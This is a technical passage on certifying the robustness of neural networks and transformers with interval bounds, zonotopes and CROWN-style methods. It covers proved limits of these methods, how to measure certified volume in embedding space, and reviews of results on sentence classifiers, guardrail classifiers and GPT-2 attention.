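Suppose a classifier has a margin of 4 at the original embedding, and the margin falls by 1, to 3, at the worst point of the region. A method that overstates this fall by a factor of 3 still proves a margin of 1. At a factor of 4, the lower bound is 0 and the proof fails, and at a factor of 22, the bound is −18 and the proof fails in the same way. The certified rate can therefore collapse over a modest increase in width or depth, even if the network's true robustness hardly changes.

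In a small region, the network is nearly linear and the margin falls in proportion to $\epsilon$. If a bound overstates that fall by some factor, the certified radius shrinks by the same factor. With three random linear layers of width 768, IBP would certify about 1/490 of the true radius and a far smaller fraction of the volume.

Wide bounds also make more neurons look unstable. Suppose the central values of a layer's ReLU inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and each input truly varies by 0.01 in either direction. Then about 0.8% of the neurons are unstable. If the bounds are 22 times too wide, 17% appear unstable, and if they are 490 times too wide, nearly all do.

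Each false alarm further loosens the bounds in the next layer. For example, a neuron whose input lies between −0.12 and −0.08 always outputs 0. If the computed radius is 22 times too large, the input interval becomes −0.54 to 0.34, and IBP bounds the output between 0 and 0.34. A zonotope verifier that used this interval would add an unnecessary generator. Backward methods would draw looser lines at the ReLU, and branch-and-bound verifiers would have one more neuron to split.

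### Boxes around balls

Boxes fit $\ell_2$ regions badly in high dimensions. In $n$ dimensions, a ball of radius $\epsilon$ touches every face of the box around it, but the box's corners are $\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon$ from the centre, which is about 28 times the ball's radius for a 768-dimensional embedding. DeepT's multi-norm zonotopes represent the ball exactly at the input. But verifiers that choose each neuron's ReLU lines from its own interval reintroduce a box after the first affine layer.

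*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to avoid much of this loss. An affine layer turns the ball into an ellipsoid, usually a tilted one. The backward method α-CROWN optimises the slopes of its ReLU lines, but the lines must hold throughout the box around the ellipsoid. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, adds a second ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates, which fits well only if the layer stretches all directions about equally. For example, if an ellipse is ten times as long as it is wide and tilts by 45 degrees, SDP-CROWN encloses it in a circle that is ten times too wide in the narrow direction.

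Affine-image propagation represents the tilted ellipsoid as the set of points $Wx + b$, with $x$ in the previous layer's ellipsoid. For the first layer this set is exact. The verifier then needs a linear function that stays below the weighted sum of the ReLU outputs throughout the set. Finding the best one would require solving a large semidefinite program, an optimisation problem with a condition on a whole matrix. Chiu and colleagues replace that condition with a stricter one based on sums of absolute values in each row. The result is still sound, and GPUs can compute it quickly. They also optimise the slopes for the new set instead of taking them from α-CROWN.

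The table gives the share of test images certified for three small image classifiers. Attacks set the upper limit in the last column.

| Classifier and $\ell_2$ radius | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard training, 0.15 | 3% | 42% | 69% | 98% |
| Digits, adversarial training, 0.25 | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| Colour photographs, adversarial training, 32/255 | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 63.5% |

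The new method took 4 to 25 seconds per image on these networks, compared with about 2.5 seconds for α-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues used the tilted ellipsoid only at the first layer, so the whole improvement comes from describing that one set better and from the freer slopes. They did not test transformers, though they cite changes to latent representations as a reason for wanting better $\ell_2$ verification.

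### Where zonotopes lose precision too

Zonotopes are exact for linear layers, but every unstable ReLU adds an error with its own factor. Errors from different neurons cannot cancel each other, so the next layer adds up their absolute values, as IBP would.

Suppose the random network of width 768 has ReLUs but no biases, and its input region is centred on zero. Every neuron in the first layer ranges from $-r$ to $r$, with $r \approx 22\epsilon$, so it is unstable. The ReLU rule halves each neuron's formula and adds an error of $r/4$. In the next layer, these errors don't cancel and add up to $22 \times r/4$, or about $5.5r$. The rest of the formula contributes only $0.5r$ because its terms do cancel.

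The zonotope's radius is therefore about $6r$, compared with $11r$ for IBP. The true radius is at most about $2.5r$, because a random matrix of this kind can at most roughly double a vector's length. If the neurons in later layers are also unstable, each layer multiplies the zonotope's radius by about 6 and IBP's by about 11, so both grow exponentially with depth. A zonotope's advantage depends heavily on how many neurons are stable. If only 1% of the neurons were unstable, the new errors would add about $0.055r$ instead of $5.5r$.

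Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) attribute this exponential growth to approximating each neuron separately. Their verifier, PRIMA, approximates neurons jointly in overlapping groups, typically of three to five, which rules out some combinations of outputs that no input can produce. It verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU classifiers and up to 34% more on tanh classifiers.

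Products cause a different kind of error. When the radii of a query and a key both double, the remainder from multiplying them quadruples. Later layers also start with radii that earlier errors have already enlarged.

Softmax can then turn wide score intervals into nearly useless bounds on the attention weights. Suppose ten tokens have equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.1, and the verifier has only a separate interval for each score.

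| Radius of each score | Range of each weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.0003 to 0.98 |

IBP's attention weights at least stay between 0 and 1, whereas a zonotope's straight-line approximations can go far outside that range.

Order reduction adds further error. A theorem in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) states that a randomised algorithm can, with high probability, approximate any zonotope in $n$ dimensions to within a factor of $1 + \delta$ using on the order of $n \log n / \delta^2$ generators. This number does not depend on how many generators the original zonotope has.

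The formula gives about 900,000 generators for the 1,280 dimensions of a ten-token sentence in BERT-tiny and an error of 10%, ignoring an unspecified constant. Storing them would take more than a billion numbers per layer. An expansion of 10% at each of 12 layers would compound to a factor of about 3. Because the algorithm succeeds only with high probability, a strict certificate would need a separate proof that the new zonotope contains the old one, which is a hard problem.

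### Proved limits of interval bounds

A better-designed network could avoid only some of these losses. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves this with a data set of three one-dimensional points. The inputs −2 and 2 belong to the negative class and 0 to the positive class, and the sign of the network's output gives the predicted class. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around all three at every radius below 1. No feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, allows IBP to certify all those regions.

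In the proof, the classes meet at −1 and 1. The output must be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so it is 0 at −1, and it is 0 at 1 for the same reason. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network has the same output at two inputs, IBP's bounds include that output for some interval strictly between them. IBP therefore cannot rule out an output of 0 on some interval inside the positive region, so it fails to certify that interval.

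This theorem requires certificates at every radius below 1, but a suitable network exists for a fixed radius of 0.99. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier proof that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it with IBP bounds as close to exact as desired. That proof does not show that the network is small or that training would find it.

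For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit. They place points 2 apart on a line, label them alternately 1 and −1, and require the network to output each label exactly. Such networks can classify these points robustly, but if there are at least $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ points, IBP cannot certify a radius $\alpha \le 1$ around all of them, however many neurons the network has. For a radius of 0.1, 25 points are enough. A neuron that switches on at one point stays on for every point further in the same direction, so the imprecision builds up along the line.

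Writing a function in a different form can tighten its bounds, within limits. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* builds each network as the difference of two networks whose outputs never decrease as their inputs increase, and bounds it by evaluating both at two opposite corners of the input box. For $x$ between 0 and 2, the function $1 - |x-1|$ ranges from 0 to 1. One split gives bounds of −2 to 2, and another gives −1 to 1. No split can give bounds narrower than 2, because the function rises by 1 and then falls by 1, and this method adds the sizes of the two changes.

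### Proved limits of convex bounds

More precise methods have limits too. Baader and colleagues study verifiers that enclose each ReLU separately in a convex shape, including DeepPoly and CROWN. The tightest such shape is a triangle bounded by $y = 0$, $y = x$ and the line joining the ends of ReLU's graph. The parallel band used by DeepZ contains this triangle, so the result also applies to DeepZ's zonotopes.

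They prove that no finite ReLU network that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has exact triangle bounds on every input box. The simplest such network computes $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle gives

$$\max(x_1, x_2) \le x_2 + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac12 = \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac12.$$

This upper bound reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. Like the three-point theorem, this result rules out exact bounds but not very close ones. For functions of a single input, however, triangle bounds can be exact for every convex piecewise-linear function with a suitable network, and IBP can be exact for the monotone ones.

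Enclosing all the neurons in a layer together still doesn't guarantee tight bounds. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) analyses the most precise method that handles one layer at a time with convex sets, ignoring how much computation it needs. It shows that for any flat-sided input region with more than one point, and any chosen error, there is a ReLU network for which the computed minimum is too low by at least that error.

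In the simplest example, the first layer's outputs fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both spikes also contains the point (1, 1), halfway between their tips, which the layer never outputs. The remaining layers compute $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, which is at least 1 on the layer's actual outputs but 0 at (1, 1).

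The same limit holds for methods that handle any fixed number of layers together, and for networks with sigmoid or tanh activations. It applies to ordinary zonotopes and to zonotopes with linear constraints on their factors, because both are convex. Polynomial zonotopes need not be convex, so the theorem does not apply to them. Adding certain ReLUs to the network without changing its function, or dividing the input region into suitable pieces, can make convex methods exact again. Branch-and-bound verifiers use the second approach.

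## How to measure the volume of embedding space that has been verified

A verifier can reach a high certified rate when tested only on tiny regions, so the rate means little without a measure of the regions' size. Volume is the obvious measure, but it is counterintuitive in hundreds of dimensions. It also depends on the shape of the input region, which is easy to confuse with the shape that the verifier propagates.

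### The input region and the propagated shape

The shape a verifier propagates to prove a claim can differ from the input region the claim covers. For example, α,β-CROWN takes a box of inputs and finds a linear lower bound on the output over that box, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

Propagating a more precise shape makes a proof more likely without changing the claim. Shrinking the input region weakens the claim, but it may also exclude a real counterexample that would have made a proof impossible.

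The four points from the first section, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), show how the choice of region alone affects the output range. The output $y_1 = 2x_1 - x_2$ is linear, so every range in the table is exact for its region.

| Region around the four points | Area | Range of $y_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Upright box | 4 | −3 to 3 |
| Box tilted by 45 degrees | 3 | −2.5 to 2 |
| Zonotope | 3 | −2 to 2 |
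| Box with two sides along lines of constant $y_1$ | 3 | −1 to 2 |
| Convex hull | 2 | −1 to 2 |

Three of the regions have the same area but give different lower bounds, because a proof depends on how far the region extends in the directions that change the output, and area doesn't measure that.

Casadio and colleagues note that most leading verifiers accept only boxes as input regions. Users can still verify a zonotope by merging its formula, $c + G\beta$, into the network's first layer, which then has weights $WG$ and bias $Wc + b$. The merged network takes the factors $\beta$ as inputs, which range over a cube, and a certificate for this cube also holds for the zonotope. The same method works for a tilted box, which is a zonotope with mutually perpendicular generators.

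### Fitting a region around sentences

The simplest region is a cube of radius $\epsilon$ around one embedding. It has the same width in every direction, whether or not real sentences vary in that direction. Casadio and colleagues instead generate rewordings of a sentence, embed them and enclose the resulting points. They compare how much computation three enclosing shapes require in $m$ dimensions, where $p$ is the number of points or generators.

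| Shape | What the user computes | Order of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Box | A lower and an upper limit for each coordinate | $m$ |
| Zonotope | A centre and $p$ generators | $mp$ |
| Convex hull | The smallest convex shape around $p$ points | $p^{m/2}$ |

For seven sentences in 30 dimensions, the last formula gives about 5 trillion steps. In 768 dimensions it gives more than $10^{324}$.

These computation figures don't all include the same steps. Finding the limits of a box also requires reading every point. The figure for a zonotope includes writing down its generators but not searching for a set of generators that fits the points well. The figure for a convex hull includes finding all of its flat sides, which some proofs don't need. For example, a linear function always reaches its minimum over the hull at one of the original points, so checking those points is enough.

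Casadio and colleagues fit their boxes more closely by rotating them to align with the directions in which the embeddings vary most, which they find by singular value decomposition. Suppose some points fill a diagonal strip 1.41 long and 0.1 wide. An upright box around the strip has an area of about 1.1, while a box aligned with the strip has an area of 0.14. The rotation adds no error because the user can merge it into the first layer.

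### Computing the volume

The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, $s_1 s_2 \cdots s_d$, so a cube of radius $\epsilon$ has volume $(2\epsilon)^d$. A ball of radius $R$ has volume

$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(\frac d2 + 1)}\,R^d,$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. The factorial in the denominator makes balls tiny in high dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has the same volume as a cube with $\epsilon = 0.074$, so equal certified radii in the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms correspond to very different amounts of space.

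The volume of a zonotope with $p$ generators is

$$V = 2^d \sum_{J} |\det G_J|.$$

$J$ runs over every choice of $d$ of the $p$ generators, and $G_J$ is the square matrix of the chosen generators. The zonotope in the table above has three generators, (½, ½), (½, 0) and (0, ½). Each of the three pairs has a determinant with absolute value ¼, so the area is $4 \times \tfrac34 = 3$.

Computing the volume of a zonotope with exactly $d$ generators requires only one determinant, but the number of determinants to sum grows very quickly as generators are added. With 1,536 generators in 768 dimensions, the sum has about $5 \times 10^{460}$ terms, too many for any computer to add one by one.

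A good estimate is still possible. The Cauchy–Binet formula from linear algebra states that $\det(GG^\top)$ equals the sum of the squares of the same determinants. If $N$ is the number of terms, it follows that

$$2^d\sqrt{\det(GG^\top)} \;\le\; V \;\le\; 2^d\sqrt{N\det(GG^\top)}.$$

In this example the two limits differ by a factor of about $10^{230}$, which is just under a factor of 2 for each of the 768 dimensions. A single determinant therefore gives the zonotope's average width to within a factor of 2.

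### Why raw volume misleads

Volume greatly exaggerates small differences in width, so the ratio of two methods' certified volumes overstates how much better one is than the other. If one method certifies a radius 10% smaller than another in 768 dimensions, its certified volume is $0.9^{768}$ times as large, or about $10^{-35}$.

Volume also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Doubling every number in an embedding, and halving the first layer's weights to compensate, leaves the classifier's behaviour unchanged but multiplies all volumes by $10^{231}$. Casadio and colleagues found that boxes built with the embedding model S-GPT had 52 to 55 orders of magnitude more volume than those built with the smaller S-BERT. If both kinds of box had 30 dimensions, as in their main experiments, the S-GPT boxes were 50 to 70 times wider per dimension. Part of that difference may be due only to S-GPT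 producing larger numbers.

A better measure is the geometric mean of the side lengths,

$$g = V^{1/d} = \exp\Bigl(\frac1d \sum_i \ln s_i\Bigr),$$

which is the side of a cube with the same volume. A radius 10% smaller then gives a $g$ 10% smaller. The logarithm of the volume contains the same information if the number of dimensions is stated alongside it. To compare two embedding models, one can divide $g$ by the same measure for a box around all the training sentences.

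Averages over many regions also need logarithms. In 768 dimensions, a cube of twice the usual width has more volume than $10^{231}$ cubes of the usual width combined, so an arithmetic mean of volumes mostly reflects the largest region. The median avoids this problem. Adding volumes can count the same space twice if regions overlap. Casadio and colleagues' total for 989 cubes is exactly 989 times the volume of one cube, with nothing subtracted for overlaps.

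The geometric mean can hide a narrow direction. If 767 sides are 0.1 long and the last is only 0.000001, $g$ is still 0.0985. A change of one millionth in that direction could move an embedding out of the region, so the shortest side is worth reporting too.

### Region size, certified rate and real text

Casadio and colleagues tested how region size affects the number of sentences covered. Their classifiers take a sentence embedding of 30 numbers and have one hidden layer of 128 neurons. One data set contains questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other contains medical queries. For both, they built regions only around sentences that the classifier should flag, then counted how many newly generated rewordings fell inside.

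The table gives the results for the medical queries and an ordinarily trained classifier. The verifier was ERAN, which uses DeepPoly's linear bounds. The fitted boxes enclose rewordings by Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites sentences. The second column gives the side length of a cube with the regions' average volume, and the last column counts all regions, certified or not.

| Regions | Equivalent side | Certified rate | Test sentences inside |
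|---|---|---|---|
| One box around the whole class | 0.52 | 0% | 37.1% |
| Cubes, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 0.10 | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Boxes fitted to rewordings | 0.12 | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| Cubes, $\epsilon = 0.005$ | 0.01 | 97.9% | 0.1% |

The smallest cubes have a high certified rate but contain only 10 of the 11,209 test sentences. The fitted boxes have about 200 times the volume of the larger cubes, yet ERAN certified ten times as many of the boxes as of those cubes. A larger region can therefore be easier to certify if it extends in the right directions.

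The chatbot questions were harder to verify. ERAN certified none of the larger cubes and only 1.8% of the boxes fitted to single-word changes. The single-word boxes contained 47.7% of the test sentences, but few of those sentences were in a certified box.

Part of the gap between cubes and fitted boxes came from ERAN's imprecision. Using Marabou, an exact solver, helped the cubes more than the fitted boxes, but it still certified only 38.0% of the larger medical cubes, compared with 61.6% of the fitted boxes.

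Casadio and colleagues also compared boxes with zonotopes as input regions, using a classifier trained to resist attacks inside the fitted boxes. The verifier CORA certified 29.1% of the rotated boxes and 55.7% of the zonotopes. But α,β-CROWN certified 88.4% of the boxes, so most of the boxes CORA failed to certify were in fact robust. Changing the verifier raised the certified share more than changing the region did. Without the zonotopes' volumes, we can't tell how much of their advantage came from covering less space.

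Training can also raise the certified rate by making the classifier flag more sentences, which has little to do with robustness. All the regions belong to the class that the classifier should flag, so every region would be certified if the classifier flagged everything. In a later experiment on the chatbot questions, training against attacks inside the regions raised the certified rate from 2.6% to 15.9%, but the share of flagged test sentences that deserved a flag fell from 95.7% to 85.0%. With the largest S-GPT model, the certified rate rose from 0.35% to 11.6%, while that share fell from 96.7% to 60.2%.

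None of these volumes measures how much text the regions cover, because any finite collection of sentences is a set of separate points with zero volume. The medical boxes fitted to rewordings fill about $10^{-20}$ of the box around the training sentences, yet contain 28.7% of the test sentences. The single box around the whole class has $10^{16}$ times their combined volume and contains only 37.1%. Even the convex hull, the tightest convex region containing a set of points, can have zero volume. For example, the hull of six sentences embedded in 30 dimensions has no volume because it is at most five-dimensional.

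Volume and the amount of text covered can move in opposite directions, as they did when Casadio and colleagues removed bad rewordings. For their later experiments, they had added rewordings by the language model Vicuna. Two people checked 50 of those for the chatbot questions and judged that 20% and 24%, respectively, no longer belonged to the original class. An automatic filter then removed every rewording whose embedding direction differed too much from the original's. The boxes' volume fell by several orders of magnitude, but the certified rate rose from 15.9% to 21.9%, and the share of test sentences inside certified boxes rose from 19.0% to 21.7%.

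Counting sentences can also mislead. On the medical data, certified boxes made up 70.6% of all boxes before filtering and contained 70.1% of the test sentences. These figures would be nearly equal if the test sentences were the same ones used to build the boxes, and Casadio and colleagues describe both sets as 16 rewordings per original sentence. The figures therefore probably measure coverage of known rewordings, and coverage of what users would type could be much lower.

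Sentences from the wrong class rarely fell inside certified regions. At most 3 of the 3,400 chatbot regions contained one, such as "You a chump".

### Regions that maximise certified volume

Casadio and colleagues fit a region to text and then ask whether a verifier can certify it. An older approach fits the region to the classifier, by looking for the largest box that a verifier can certify around an input. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, gave each coordinate its own radius $\epsilon_j$ and solved

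$$\max_{\epsilon} \sum_j \ln \epsilon_j \quad\text{subject to a certified margin of at least } \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number. The sum is the log-volume of the box, apart from a constant.

A linear classifier with two inputs shows the effect of allowing different radii for each coordinate. Suppose the margin is 4 at the original input and can fall by up to $4\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$ over the box. With equal radii, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.8, which gives an area of 2.56. The best unequal radii are 0.5 and 2, which give an area of 4. These radii divide the margin equally between the coordinates, so the second coordinate, which has a quarter of the first's influence, gets four times the radius.

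The new certified box has a larger area than the original square but allows less change in the classifier's most sensitive input. A sentence whose embedding differs by 0.7 in the first coordinate was inside the square but is outside the box. Coordinates with almost no influence get very large radii and can account for most of the gain in volume.

For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues bound each neuron with both IBP and parallel lines, then keep the tighter limit on each side. These bounds have gradients with respect to the radii, so an optimiser can adjust all the radii together. If the final box narrowly fails the check, the program shrinks it by 1% at a time until it passes.

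They tested the method on image classifiers, with pixel values from −1 to 1. For an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, the average geometric-mean radius rose from 0.0295 with equal radii to 0.0349. This gain is only 18% per dimension, but over 784 pixels it corresponds to a factor of about 10^57 in volume. For a version trained to resist attacks, the average rose from 0.069 to 0.168. The largest gain in radius was a factor of 5.2, for a classifier of photographed house numbers.

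Liu and colleagues suggested, as a next step, rotating the boxes to enlarge the certified region. Casadio and colleagues later rotated their boxes to fit the sentences instead.

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, obtained even larger gains in volume. Their classifier first projects an image onto the few hundred directions in which the training images vary most. It then adds random noise many times and returns the most common label, which gives certificates that hold with high probability. The projection discards all other directions, so no change in them, however large, can affect the label.

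The median certified volume was 706 orders of magnitude larger than the best competing method's for small colour photographs, and 2,453 orders larger for house numbers. With 3,072 numbers per image, these are factors of 1.7 and 6.3 per dimension. The certified radii within the projected space were similar to those of ordinary noise-based certificates, so the gain came from the discarded directions. Protection in those directions is useful, because Pfrommer and colleagues showed that attacks confined to them can fool an ordinary classifier. But an embedding classifier could gain certified volume in the same way without certifying any more sentences.

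### Guardrail classifiers

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied fitted regions to guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's prompts and answers for harmful content. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each uses a transformer to turn a whole exchange into one vector $x$, then computes a harmfulness score $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The classifier flags the exchange if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

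Kezins and colleagues verified only this last step. They collected the vectors of 10,000 exchanges labelled harmful from ToxiGen, a data set of machine-generated hateful text, and enclosed them in a rotated box. The lowest value before the sigmoid is

$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i),$$

where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the limits of the box, and $w$ is in the same rotated coordinates. The sigmoid always increases, so the lowest score in the box is exactly $\sigma(z_{\min})$. If it exceeds $\tau$, the classifier flags every point in the box. The check takes one pass through the coordinates, even for Llama.

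This formula is interval bound propagation applied to one linear layer and one activation, where it is exact. A failed check therefore means that the box contains a point below the threshold, not that the bounds were loose.

Kezins and colleagues tried a single box for each classifier, then split the vectors into clusters and gave each cluster its own box, but every configuration failed. They used two thresholds. One gave the best balance between detecting harmful exchanges and not flagging harmless ones in a test set of 100 each. The other, pessimistic threshold was low enough to catch all 100 harmful exchanges. For Llama, the two thresholds were the same. Each clustered configuration has one overall result, which doesn't show how many of its boxes failed.

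Some of the harmful exchanges used to build the single boxes already scored far below both thresholds, so the shape of the boxes wasn't the decisive problem.

| Classifier | Balanced threshold | Pessimistic threshold | Lowest score of a known harmful exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

Any region containing all 10,000 vectors, including their convex hull, must fail. Running the classifier on the 10,000 exchanges would have been enough to show this. The region's shape may matter more for the clustered boxes, because the clustering method can leave outliers unclustered. A box can also fail because of an empty corner, even if the classifier flags every exchange in the box. Kezins and colleagues could not turn the failing points back into text, so nobody knows whether any prompt reaches those corners.

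A successful certificate would also have covered only some harmful exchanges. A separate test measured how many of 100 harmful exchanges fell inside boxes built from 9,900 others. A single box contained 83% of them for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama. Using several boxes raised Llama's figure to at most 28% and let in more harmless exchanges.

They attribute Llama's low figure to harmful content being spread widely through its vector space, but the number of dimensions may explain much of it. A new value from the same distribution falls outside the range of 9,900 earlier values with probability 2/9,901. If the coordinates were independent, a new point would be inside the box with probability

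$$\Bigl(1 - \frac{2}{9901}\Bigr)^d.$$

This is 86% for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 model, close to the measured 83%. For Llama's 4,096 dimensions it is 44%, so more than half of new points would fall outside even if harmful exchanges were no more spread out.

As an alternative to boxes, Kezins and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the harmful vectors. A linear function of a Gaussian vector is also Gaussian, so they could calculate the share of the modelled distribution that scores above the threshold:

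$$P = \sum_c \pi_c \left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} - (w\cdot\mu_c + b)}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_c w}}\right)\right].$$

Component $c$ has weight $\pi_c$, mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Classifier | Coverage at balanced threshold | Coverage at pessimistic threshold |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% |
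| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% |

With the lower thresholds, BERT would flag 59 of the 100 harmless exchanges in the test set, and GPT-2 would flag 83. BERT's coverage of 100% is a rounded probability, since at least one known harmful exchange scores below its pessimistic threshold.

The calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but real exchanges may not follow that distribution. At the balanced threshold, BERT caught 86% of the harmful test exchanges, compared with a modelled coverage of 55%. Llama caught all of them, compared with a modelled 80%. Either the Gaussian models fit poorly or the 100 test exchanges were easier than the 10,000 used to fit the models. Counting how many of the 10,000 score above the threshold would help distinguish these explanations without assuming a shape for the distribution.

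## What has been measured on transformers: precision and running time

Zhang and colleagues ran constrained polynomial zonotopes (CPZ), CROWN and IBP on the same queries, in transformers ranging from 1,218 parameters to 355 million. Their main query is whether, for one attention head and one position in the sentence, the same token receives the most attention throughout the region. All tokens may vary together within the region, each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$.

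### Certified rates by model and layer

| Model and layer | $\epsilon$ | CPZ | CROWN | IBP | Attack limit | CPZ time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test network, first | 0.02 | 85.0% | 72.5% | 57.5% | 85.0% | under 0.1 s |
| BERT-tiny, second | 0.002 | 92.5% | 51.2% | 3.8% | 95.0% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-2, first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% | 5 s |
| GPT-2, second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% | 22 s |
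| GPT-2, third | 0.001 | 27.1% | 4.2% | 21.9% | 62.5% | not given |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 90.9% | 2,700 s |

The attack limit is the share of queries for which neither random sampling nor a gradient search found a counterexample. The results for second and third layers depend on a sampled error term, so they are not strict proofs.

CPZ certified the most queries in every row, but its lead over IBP varied from 5 to 89 percentage points. The gap between CPZ and the attack limit grows with model size, from 2.5 points for BERT-tiny to 30 for GPT-2's second layer and 50 for GPT-2 medium, where checking one sample took 45 minutes.

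These rates come from few sentences. The 80 BERT-tiny queries cover five sentences, as do the 480 queries for each of GPT-2's first two layers. The GPT-2 medium row covers three sentences, and the third-layer row covers one. Queries about the same sentence share a region, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The 95% confidence interval that Zhang and colleagues give for BERT-tiny, 84% to 97%, is too narrow because it assumes the queries are independent.

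The 22 seconds reported for GPT-2's second layer may be an error. The appendix gives about 130 seconds for enclosing the first layer's outputs and 90 seconds for the attention check, a total of about 220 seconds, which is ten times as long.

In BERT-tiny's first layer, IBP did almost as well as CPZ:

| $\epsilon$ | CPZ | IBP | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| 0.002 | 96.2% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
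| 0.005 | 93.8% | 86.2% | 98.8% |

At $\epsilon = 0.002$, IBP's rate falls from 94.4% in the first layer to 3.8% in the second. Even 3.8% overstates how well IBP would do on its own, because all the methods started the second layer from the same zonotope. The figure therefore measures only how well IBP handles one attention step given good input bounds. On its own, IBP would have had to pass through the first layer's normalisation, where the lower bound on the variance approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues report that IBP's bounds then become about $10^{15}$ wide.

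First-layer scores need much less approximation, and there CPZ can be as good as any method. On a network with 16 coordinates per token, its rate equalled the attack limit at all six radii:

| $\epsilon$ | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPZ and attack limit | 95.0% | 86.2% | 68.8% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 28.8% |
| CROWN | 87.5% | 67.5% | 33.8% | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% |

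On GPT-2, CROWN did worse than IBP, though it did better on BERT-tiny. One reason is that this version of IBP is better than the plain layer-by-layer kind. The quadratic part of an attention score depends on the input through the product of the query and key weight matrices, $W_Q^\top W_K$. This IBP multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so the contributions of a head's 64 dimensions can partly cancel. CROWN bounds each dimension's product separately and adds up the errors. With random weights, I expect the lack of cancellation to make the bound on the quadratic part looser by a factor of about 6 for 64 dimensions and 1.7 for four.

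BERT-tiny's heads also have 64 dimensions, so head size cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-2's vectors are six times as wide, which gives the quadratic part many more terms relative to the linear part.

In the first layer, the bounds are precise enough to tell attention heads apart. Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to repeated names. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, Zhang and colleagues certified one head's top target for every prompt at $\epsilon = 0.0005$, but the other's for only one. They also replaced the box around a BERT-tiny sentence with a zonotope around five rewordings of it, up to 3,500 times as wide. With the box, they certified nearly every query for both first-layer heads. With the zonotope, the certified rate was 43–57% for one head and 0–57% for the other, depending on the set of rewordings.

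### Precision and time on the smallest network

The test network has two layers, four tokens and eight coordinates per token. It is small enough for a polynomial zonotope to pass through every operation of the first layer with no sampled error term. The table gives rates and times at $\epsilon = 0.01$.

| Method | First layer | Time | Second layer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% | 0.3 s | 0% | 2 s |
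| CROWN | 90.0% | 0.5 s | 60.0% | 6 s |
| Polynomial zonotope, no constraints | 90.0% | 0.5 s | 57.5% | 237 s |
| CPZ | 92.5% | 0.5 s | 85.0% | 237 s |
| Attack limit | 92.5% | 2 s | 87.5% | 13 s |

In the second layer, CPZ certified 25 percentage points more than CROWN but took 40 times as long. Without constraints, the polynomial zonotope took just as long as CPZ and certified slightly less than CROWN.

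Part of CPZ's advantage over the plain polynomial zonotope comes from comparing the scores directly instead of going through softmax first, rather than from its constraints. In the first layer no constraint is active yet, so this choice accounts for the whole difference, which is 2.5 points at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 12.5 at $\epsilon = 0.02$. A plain polynomial zonotope could compare scores directly too.

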